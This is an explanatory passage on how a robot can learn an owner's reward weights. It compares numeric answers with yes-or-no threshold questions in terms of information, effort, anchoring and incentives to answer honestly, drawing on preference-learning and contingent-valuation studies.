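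A wrong response model causes more serious errors with yes-or-no answers than with numbers. Hanemann and Kanninen report that the ratios between weights often stay accurate when the curve has the wrong shape, but the overall level doesn't. The robot might correctly learn that a vase is worth 40 minutes and still be wrong about whether a late delivery is worth making at all.

Extra terms can also make it impossible to recover the rewards from people's answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if every comparison may have its own default answer, any set of rewards can fit the data perfectly. If 73 per cent of people choose a late parcel over a broken vase, they may prefer the late parcel, or they may have no preference and a habit of choosing the option on the left. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because each adds another unknown default. Using a single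 q for everyone is a strong assumption, but restrictions like it make it possible to estimate the rewards. The designer can test this assumption with the reversed questions described earlier.

### Features the robot doesn't have

Suppose the robot is late because it goes through the garden, and it then tracks mud onto the floor. The owner would take off 10 points for the mud, but the robot has no feature for it. Her accurate values are now −5 for A, −30 for B and −50 for C. Least squares gives −2.33 per minute and −38.3 per vase, so most of the penalty for mud ends up in the weight on lateness.

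These weights lead to bad decisions when lateness and mud no longer occur together. Suppose a clean indoor route takes one minute longer than a route with a 5 per cent risk of breaking a vase. The true penalty is 1 point for the delay and 2 for the risk, so the robot should take the slower route. Under its own weights, the penalties are 2.33 and 1.92, so it takes the faster route past the vases.

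Changing the form of the question doesn't help. If the robot asks whether A is worth at least 0, the owner truthfully says no, and the robot concludes that each minute lowers the reward by more than 2 points. If it proposes −1.7 for A, the value its fitted weights give, she changes the figure to −5. The robot refits and proposes −1.7 again. An owner who keeps making the same correction is more likely to be seeing something the robot can't than to be stubborn or careless.

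A missing feature can also look like random error, and Wilde and colleagues list it among the reasons people's answers seem noisy. If mud were equally common on punctual and late deliveries, least squares would still get the other weights right on average, apart from a constant, and the effect of the mud would look like inconsistency in the owner's answers. Hanemann and Kanninen warn that with yes-or-no answers, even a missing feature unrelated to the others changes the estimated weights, because it flattens the response curve. Proofs that a method will find the right rewards usually exclude this problem by assumption. Kong and Yang's proof, for instance, assumes that the program can fit the true response curve.

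The errors left in the robot's predictions are the best clue to a missing feature. If its predictions are always too high for late deliveries and too low for punctual ones, the designer should look at what else happens when the robot is late. Once mud is on the list of features, the three answers the robot already has are enough to set the weights at −1 for a minute, −40 for a vase and −10 for the mud.

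## Comparing the two kinds of question: information, effort and truthfulness

An owner who says that the penalty for breaking a vase is 40 points usually gives her robot more information than one who agrees that it is 50 or less. A designer can use the response models to calculate how much more, and the difference is often smaller than it seems. The designer also has to consider how tiring each kind of question is and whether the owner gains anything by distorting her answer.

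### How much one answer is worth

Suppose the owner's real penalty is 40 and her error has a standard deviation of 10 points, whether she states a number or answers yes or no. Statisticians measure the information in an answer by how much it sharpens an estimate. With twice the information in each answer, an estimate from many answers has half the variance. A yes-or-no answer carries this fraction of the information in a number:

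φ(z)² ÷ [Φ(z) × (1 − Φ(z))]

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and her real penalty, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is, as before, the share of the curve below z.

| Question | Chance that she says yes | Information, compared with a number | Answers needed to match 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the penalty 40 or less? | 50% | 64% | 157 |
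| Is it 50 or less? | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| Is it 60 or less? | 98% | 13% | 763 |

The 64 per cent is 2/π, rounded, and no threshold can do better. The robot reaches it only by proposing the number it is trying to find. That is also the hardest question for the owner, who is equally likely to say yes or no. She can answer the question about 60 easily, but anyone whose penalty was well below 60 would give the same answer, so the robot learns little about how far below 60 hers is.

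The ratio is similar in surveys. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, cite a simulation by Vossler and Holladay in which about 125 open answers gave as precise an average as 200 yes-or-no answers, a ratio of 0.625. However, the answers in that simulation varied because of differences between people as well as error.

An edited number also carries less information than one she gives independently. If her answer moves 30 per cent of the way towards the robot's proposal and her error stays the same size, the edited number carries 0.7² = 49 per cent as much information, even if the robot knows exactly how strong the pull is.

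These fractions describe many answers about a penalty the robot has nearly found. For a first question, bits are a more useful measure. The robot learns one bit from an error-free answer when yes and no were equally likely. Suppose the penalty is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100.

| Standard deviation of her error | Bits from a number | Bits from "is it 50 or less?" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
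| 1 | 4.6 | 0.97 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.5 |

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so threshold questions make poor use of a person who can give precise values. As the person's error grows, most of the extra digits in a stated number are noise, and the advantage of asking for a number shrinks to about one and a half times the information of a yes-or-no answer.

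Match questions give less information. If the person answering makes no errors, "is it within 5 of 50?" gives 0.47 bits, because the robot can already predict that the answer will probably be no. With an error of 10 points, the question gives only 0.14 bits.

This comparison assumes that she is equally accurate in both formats. If she is steadier when answering yes or no, the advantage of numbers can disappear. A number with an error of 12.5 points carries about as much information as a yes-or-no answer with an error of 10 points and a perfectly placed threshold. If the threshold is two standard deviations off, however, the two formats would be equally informative only if her error in stating numbers were nearly 28 points. The calculation also ignores errors that averaging doesn't remove, such as anchoring or confusing reward with long-term value.

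### Questions that are worth asking

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that informative questions can be hard to answer. In its example, a robot has to learn how fast its user would like it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot splits the range in half, it asks whether she would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, and she can't tell the difference. The paper proves that two identical options would satisfy one popular rule for choosing questions, which tries to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

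Their remedy is to choose the question with the highest value of

information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

For the threshold at 50, with an error of 10, the information is 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 bits. The owner is unsure only if her penalty is near 50, and over a range of 100 points it probably isn't. Once the robot has narrowed the penalty to between 37.5 and 43.75, both it and the owner are almost guessing about a threshold in the middle, and the information drops to about 0.015 bits. The robot should stop asking well before then. Bıyık and colleagues set a minimum amount of information that makes each question worth asking, and prove that, under their rule, stopping is right exactly when no remaining question exceeds its minimum.

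Fifteen people answered the questions in two simulated tasks, and 12 people did so with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by the popular rule and 15 chosen by information, in mixed order. People found the questions chosen by information easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. Each question was a choice between two movements, but the formula applies equally to thresholds. It depends on a correct model of the person's errors. If the robot assumes an error of 2 points when the real one is 10, it will keep asking long after the person's answers have become guesses.

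### How tiring the questions are

Designers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect comparisons to be easier. Metz and colleagues call this an assumption, and user studies only partly support it.

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), had 144 people teach a program in four ways. Half of them taught it to land a simulated spacecraft by flying the craft themselves, giving a video of a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, picking the better of two videos, or marking the best stretch of one video. They found marking the best stretch the most demanding. Choosing between two videos took longer than judging one, felt harder, and left them less confident in their answers.

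The other half worked with captions for photographs, and two of their tasks closely resemble supplying and confirming. People typed their own caption in one task and gave a proposed caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in the other. They were more confident about the captions they typed, and their ratings of mental effort showed no clear difference between the two tasks. Typing took longer once the researchers removed extreme times, and people ranked the thumbs task first overall and typing third.

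Koppol and colleagues had expected questions with more possible answers to be harder, but typing a caption, which allows any words, was among the easiest. They suggest that people don't consider all the possible answers. An owner asked for a penalty may likewise think of only two or three figures. But most people have had years of practice at naming what is in a photograph, and very little at deciding how many points to deduct for a broken vase.

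Wilde and colleagues compared choices with a slider in two experiments, with 18 and 14 people. Participants watched pairs of movements by a robot serving a drink. For some pairs they picked the better one or said "about equal", and for others they moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred it. After ten questions of each kind, the weights learned from the slider predicted further answers better, but those answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the slider. People rated the choices slightly but consistently easier, and they were about equally satisfied with the behaviour the robot learned from each. A slider between two options is easier to use than a bare number because people can see both options.

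More recent evidence is limited. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated how well captions fitted images, taking about ten seconds per rating, and also made comparisons. The comparisons were not significantly faster, although people found them more natural and less ambiguous. Each comparison required roughly twice as much reading, so the decision itself may have been quicker. A threshold question avoids the extra reading because the owner considers one outcome and one number. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers, who had already read both answers, needed little extra time to name an amount.

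The total number of questions can matter more than the difficulty of each. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) is about robots that assist people with paralysis. The robot could be set up in 18 ways, so comparing every pair would have taken 153 questions. Participants answered about 41 in the half hour allowed and were severely fatigued. Rating each setup once would have taken 18 questions, and a program that chose its comparisons well would also have needed far fewer than 153.

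People take longer to answer when the options are nearly equal, so response time gives the robot another clue. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* analyses 31,854 comparisons in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A slow yes to a threshold question could therefore mean that the owner's penalty is near the threshold. The clue is weak, since response time provided only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, and judging angles differs from judging what one wants.

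None of these experiments compared asking people to state a reward with asking them to respond to a proposed one. The caption task comes closest in form, but the best comparisons for numbers come from surveys about money.

### The same thing asked both ways

Bateman, Langford and colleagues (1995), in *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies*, interviewed 2,897 people at the Norfolk Broads, an English wetland at risk of flooding from the sea. They asked how much extra tax people would pay over the coming year to prevent the flooding.

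| Question | Estimated payment |
|---|---|
| How much would you pay? | £67 |
| Would you pay this amount? (three rounds, doubling or halving, then an open question) | £75 |
| Would you pay this amount? (one amount, from £1 to £500) | About £140, or £111 if the estimate ignores payments above £500 |

The yes-or-no estimate of £140 comes from a fitted curve and depends heavily on the curve's upper end. If the highest price had been £100, the same method of cutting off the curve would have given £59. The curve reaches one half at about £143, so the £140 is closer to a median than to an average. The median open answer was only £30. The average open answer also depends on a few people, because leaving out the highest 5 per cent of answers lowers it to £47.

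But the difference between the formats doesn't depend on the curve. More people said yes to a given price than offered at least that much when naming the amount themselves. In the middle format, the first price still influenced the final open answer. Doubling that price raised the answer by about 30 per cent, according to the fitted relationship.

A British study of screening for bowel cancer found the same order. According to *Eliciting willingness to pay* (2003), yes-or-no questions produced significantly higher values than open questions or a list of amounts to choose from, and the reasons people gave for their answers also differed by format. Open questions and the list produced similar values, but *Willingness to pay for colorectal cancer screening* (Frew, 2003) reports that more people completed the list. A bidding game, which raised or lowered the price after each answer, gave values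 between those from the yes-or-no questions and those from the other two formats. In *Comparing willingness-to-pay*, Frew, Wolstenholme and Whynes ran the game in interviews with 106 people and the other formats by questionnaire, so some of the difference between the game and the other formats may come from talking to an interviewer.

*A systematic review on the direct approach to elicit the demand-side cost-effectiveness threshold* collects estimates of what people would pay for better health. The median from single yes-or-no questions was about nine times the median from open questions. But only two studies used single yes-or-no questions alone, and they covered different people and places from the studies that used open questions. Bidding games had a lower median than open questions, the reverse of Frew's result. The two British studies are better evidence because each used several kinds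 of question about the same thing.

Both groups of researchers consider anchoring and yes-saying as explanations for the high values from yes-or-no questions. Bateman and colleagues also suspect that some people understated their values in the open format, hoping that others would pay. A few people instead named sums up to five times their yearly spending on recreation and the environment.

### Choosing and matching

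Two question formats can produce different answers even if no respondent is anchored, inclined to agree or answering strategically. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed this in 1988 using pairs of options that each had two features. Some people chose between the options, while others saw the same pair with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive, a task called *matching*.

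In one pair of road safety programmes, the first would cut deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the second to 570 at a cost of $12 million. The first saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. About two thirds of the people who chose between the programmes took the first, so they valued a life at more than that. Only about 4 per cent of those who filled in a missing number gave one that implied the same preference.

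Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give the more important feature more weight when choosing than when matching. A person choosing between programmes can pick the one that does better on the feature she cares about most. To fill in a missing cost, she has to work out how much money offsets 70 lives, which draws her attention to the rate of exchange.

The same effect might change a robot's weights. Suppose the robot asks its owner how late a parcel would have to be to be as bad as a broken vase, and she says 40 minutes. It then offers her a choice between a parcel 50 minutes late and an on-time parcel with a broken vase. According to her first answer, she should accept the broken vase. But if a vase seems more important to her than a wait, she may choose the late parcel, which implies that a broken vase is worse than a 50-minute delay. The two answers would be inconsistent, and a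 program fitting weights to them would treat the inconsistency as random error.

A number question is a kind of matching, and a threshold question becomes a choice when the robot words it as an offer. The robot should therefore expect offers to give higher weights than number questions for whatever the owner considers most important. This also fits the surveys, if people consider a wetland or their health more important than a modest sum of money. Neither task is inherently more correct. Matching may be a better guide to careful trade-offs, while choosing is closer to what the owner will do when the robot presents her with two options.

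### Which is nearer the truth

The formats give more similar results when real money changes hands. In 1996 Thomas Brown, Patricia Champ and colleagues asked for real and hypothetical donations to an environmental project, using both open and yes-or-no questions. The format affected the hypothetical donations far more than the real ones. Zawojska and Krawczyk describe a laboratory experiment by Vossler and Zawojska that made truthful answers the best strategy in every format. Estimates from single yes-or-no questions, pairs of yes-or-no questions, payment cards and open questions were then statistically indistinguishable.

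This suggests that much of the gap in ordinary surveys comes from what people think will happen to their answers, but it doesn't show that the open answers were accurate. People generally say they would pay more than they do, so a high yes-or-no estimate from a hypothetical question is suspect. However, an open answer can be too low for strategic reasons. When the two formats disagree and nobody pays, a designer has no good reason to assume the lower figure is correct.

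### When honesty is the best policy

A single take-it-or-leave-it price can remove the reason to lie. Suppose a council will build a flood defence and charge everyone £50 if most people vote for it. Someone who values the defence at £80 gains £30 if it goes ahead, so she should vote yes. Someone who values it at £30 would lose £20, so he should vote no. Neither can lower the price or improve the defence by voting the other way.

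Bateman and colleagues list the conditions that give people a reason to answer honestly. People must believe that the project will go ahead if enough of them support it, that approval depends on the stated cost, and that they will have to pay it. Someone who thinks she will never get the bill can say yes to any project she likes. Offering a second price also weakens the reason to be honest, since a person who expects one may refuse the first in the hope that the second will be lower.

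An open question leaves people to guess what effect their answer will have. Those who want the project have a reason to overstate its value if they think the total decides whether it goes ahead, while anyone who expects to pay the amount they state has a reason to understate it. Zawojska and Krawczyk add that someone who expects the project to cost her more than it is worth to her often does best to say zero.

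The same thing can happen with a robot that several people share. Suppose three housemates think the penalty for breaking a vase should be 10, 20 and 40 points respectively, and the robot uses the average of their answers, 23.3. The third housemate can raise the average to her preferred 40 by answering 90. If the robot uses the middle answer instead, the penalty is 20 whether she answers 40 or 90, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. The incentive to exaggerate comes from the rule for combining the answers, and a different rule can remove it without changing the question.

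Threshold questions don't automatically encourage honesty either. If the robot asks whether the penalty is 50 or less and uses the answer to adjust its estimate, the person answering can say no to push the estimate up. The robot can remove this incentive by making a specific offer, such as "Shall I take the fast route today, with a 5 per cent risk to the vase?", and using her answer only to decide today's delivery. She then does best to say what she wants.

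An owner with a robot to herself has much less reason to mislead it, because it is trying to do what she wants. After an accident, she might still overstate the penalty to make the robot more careful. This may work for a while if the robot underestimates its risk of knocking things over, but the weight will be wrong once an engineer corrects that estimate.

With money, asking for a number can give people as little reason to misstate their value as offering a fixed price does, under a rule that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Suppose punctual delivery of a parcel is worth $6 to the owner. She states the most she would pay, and the robot then draws a fee at random. If the fee is no higher than her figure, she pays the fee and gets the parcel on time. As with a fixed price, her answer decides whether she buys but not what she pays. If she says $9 and the fee is $8, she pays $8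 for something worth $6. If she says $3 and the fee is $4, she misses the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to her.

This requires a real sale, which is impossible for a plan that exists only on paper. Zawojska and Krawczyk tried to get around this problem with a method called *choice-matching*. They asked 195 people in Warsaw for the highest yearly tax they would hypothetically pay for solar panels in public places. They also asked each person to divide 1,000 złoty (a little over €200) between themselves and a charity that plants forests, and carried out the division for a few people drawn at random.

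In one group, the researchers told people that some of those drawn would get the average division of participants who had named a similar tax for the solar panels, instead of their own. Someone who named a high tax to look generous might then give most of the money to the forest, because she would be grouped with people who really valued the panels. Someone who named too low a tax might give less than she wanted. If people who value solar panels also give more to forests, participants do best by answering honestly about the panels.

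The average stated tax was 300 złoty in the group with the rule and 198 in the group without it. The medians were closer, at 120 and 100. Fewer people said zero in the group with the rule (5) than in the other group (11). These results fit the view that people give answers that are too low when asked ordinary open questions, which would explain part of the gap between open and yes-or-no surveys.

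The evidence that the higher answers were more honest is indirect, because the researchers could not observe true values. The two amounts were only weakly correlated, at about 0.19 in the group with the rule. When Zawojska and Krawczyk asked 166 other people about this link, only about half expected generous givers to offer more for the panels. The rule was also hard to follow. Only 58 per cent of people given the rule said they definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Some of the increase in answers could come from reading a longer explanation, though the two groups rated the solar panels as equally important.

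Using such a rule for a household robot would take more effort than it saves. The rule makes more sense for a company that sets one reward function for thousands of customers with conflicting interests.

### Using both kinds of question

A robot can switch between formats by comparing how much information each possible question would give with how much effort it would take to answer. With an error of 10 points, a first number gives about as much information as 2.1 threshold answers, so asking for the number is more efficient if it takes the owner less than 2.1 times as long.

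In *INQUIRE* (2022), Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues built a program that makes this kind of comparison before every question. It can ask a teacher to demonstrate a task, correct a movement, choose between two movements, or call one good or bad. When the researchers assigned all four the same effort, the program usually asked for one demonstration and then for choices. When they set the effort values at 20, 15, 10 and 5, it asked for more good-or-bad judgements. On average across four simulated tasks, it learned better than programs that used only one type of question.

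Simulated teachers gave all the answers, the researchers assumed how much effort each of the four types takes, and none of the types asks for a number. The program also divides information by the logarithm of the effort, so it treats a demonstration that takes four times the effort of a good-or-bad judgement as taking only 1.9 times the effort. That ratio depends on the unit of effort, and it falls to 1.6 if the designer doubles every effort value. A designer who has measured answering times would do better to divide by the times themselves.

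*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines formats in a different order to pick the best few items from a longer list. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are often cheaper and can find the likely winners. Comparisons can then rank those few better than ratings can. Here too, people never state or confirm a numerical reward.

For rewards, the natural equivalent is to ask for a number first, which also guards against anchoring, and confirm it later. Suppose the robot knows nothing about the penalty until the owner gives a number, with an error of 10 points, and then uses that number as the threshold for a yes-or-no question. If her errors are independent, her answer carries on average about 48 per cent of the information in a second number. However, she will probably remember her number and agree with it. A check a few weeks later, in the form of an offer, would be a better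 test and would also catch slips such as a missing minus sign.

Surveys have often given people the number first, but using this order to set a robot's rewards is still only a proposal.

The robot can also ask for numbers by default and save threshold questions for the few rewards that could change an important decision. Suppose the owner has said 40, again with an error of 10. If the fast route carries a 5 per cent risk to the vase, the robot should accept a three-minute delay instead only if the penalty is above 60. The chance that her real penalty is that high is only about 2 per cent, so the robot doesn't need to ask another question. If the risk rises to 7 per cent, the threshold falls to about 43, and the chance that her real penalty is higher is 39 per cent.

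A threshold question would be of little use here, because if her penalty is 40, the wrong route loses her only 0.2 points. The questions she finds hardest are often about nearly equal plans, so the robot can skip them unless it will repeat the choice thousands of times. It should save threshold questions for cases where a wrong answer would have serious consequences, such as when a heavy load might fall on someone. Regan and Boutilier's simulations support choosing thresholds by regret, but the added step of starting from stated numbers is untested.

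A company that relies mainly on confirmations can audit them by hiding the proposal from a few customers, just as a robot can hide it in a few of its questions. Suppose 540 customers who saw a proposed penalty give answers that average 46, and 60 who saw none give answers that average 40, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only six customers in the second group, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

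Bateman and colleagues made essentially this comparison by putting open and yes-or-no questions to separate groups, but they did it for research rather than as an ongoing check on a system that learns rewards. Such an audit can show that the format affects the answers, but not which format is right. To find that out, the company could make some customers a real offer, such as a discount for accepting the riskier route, and see which set of numbers better predicts who takes it.
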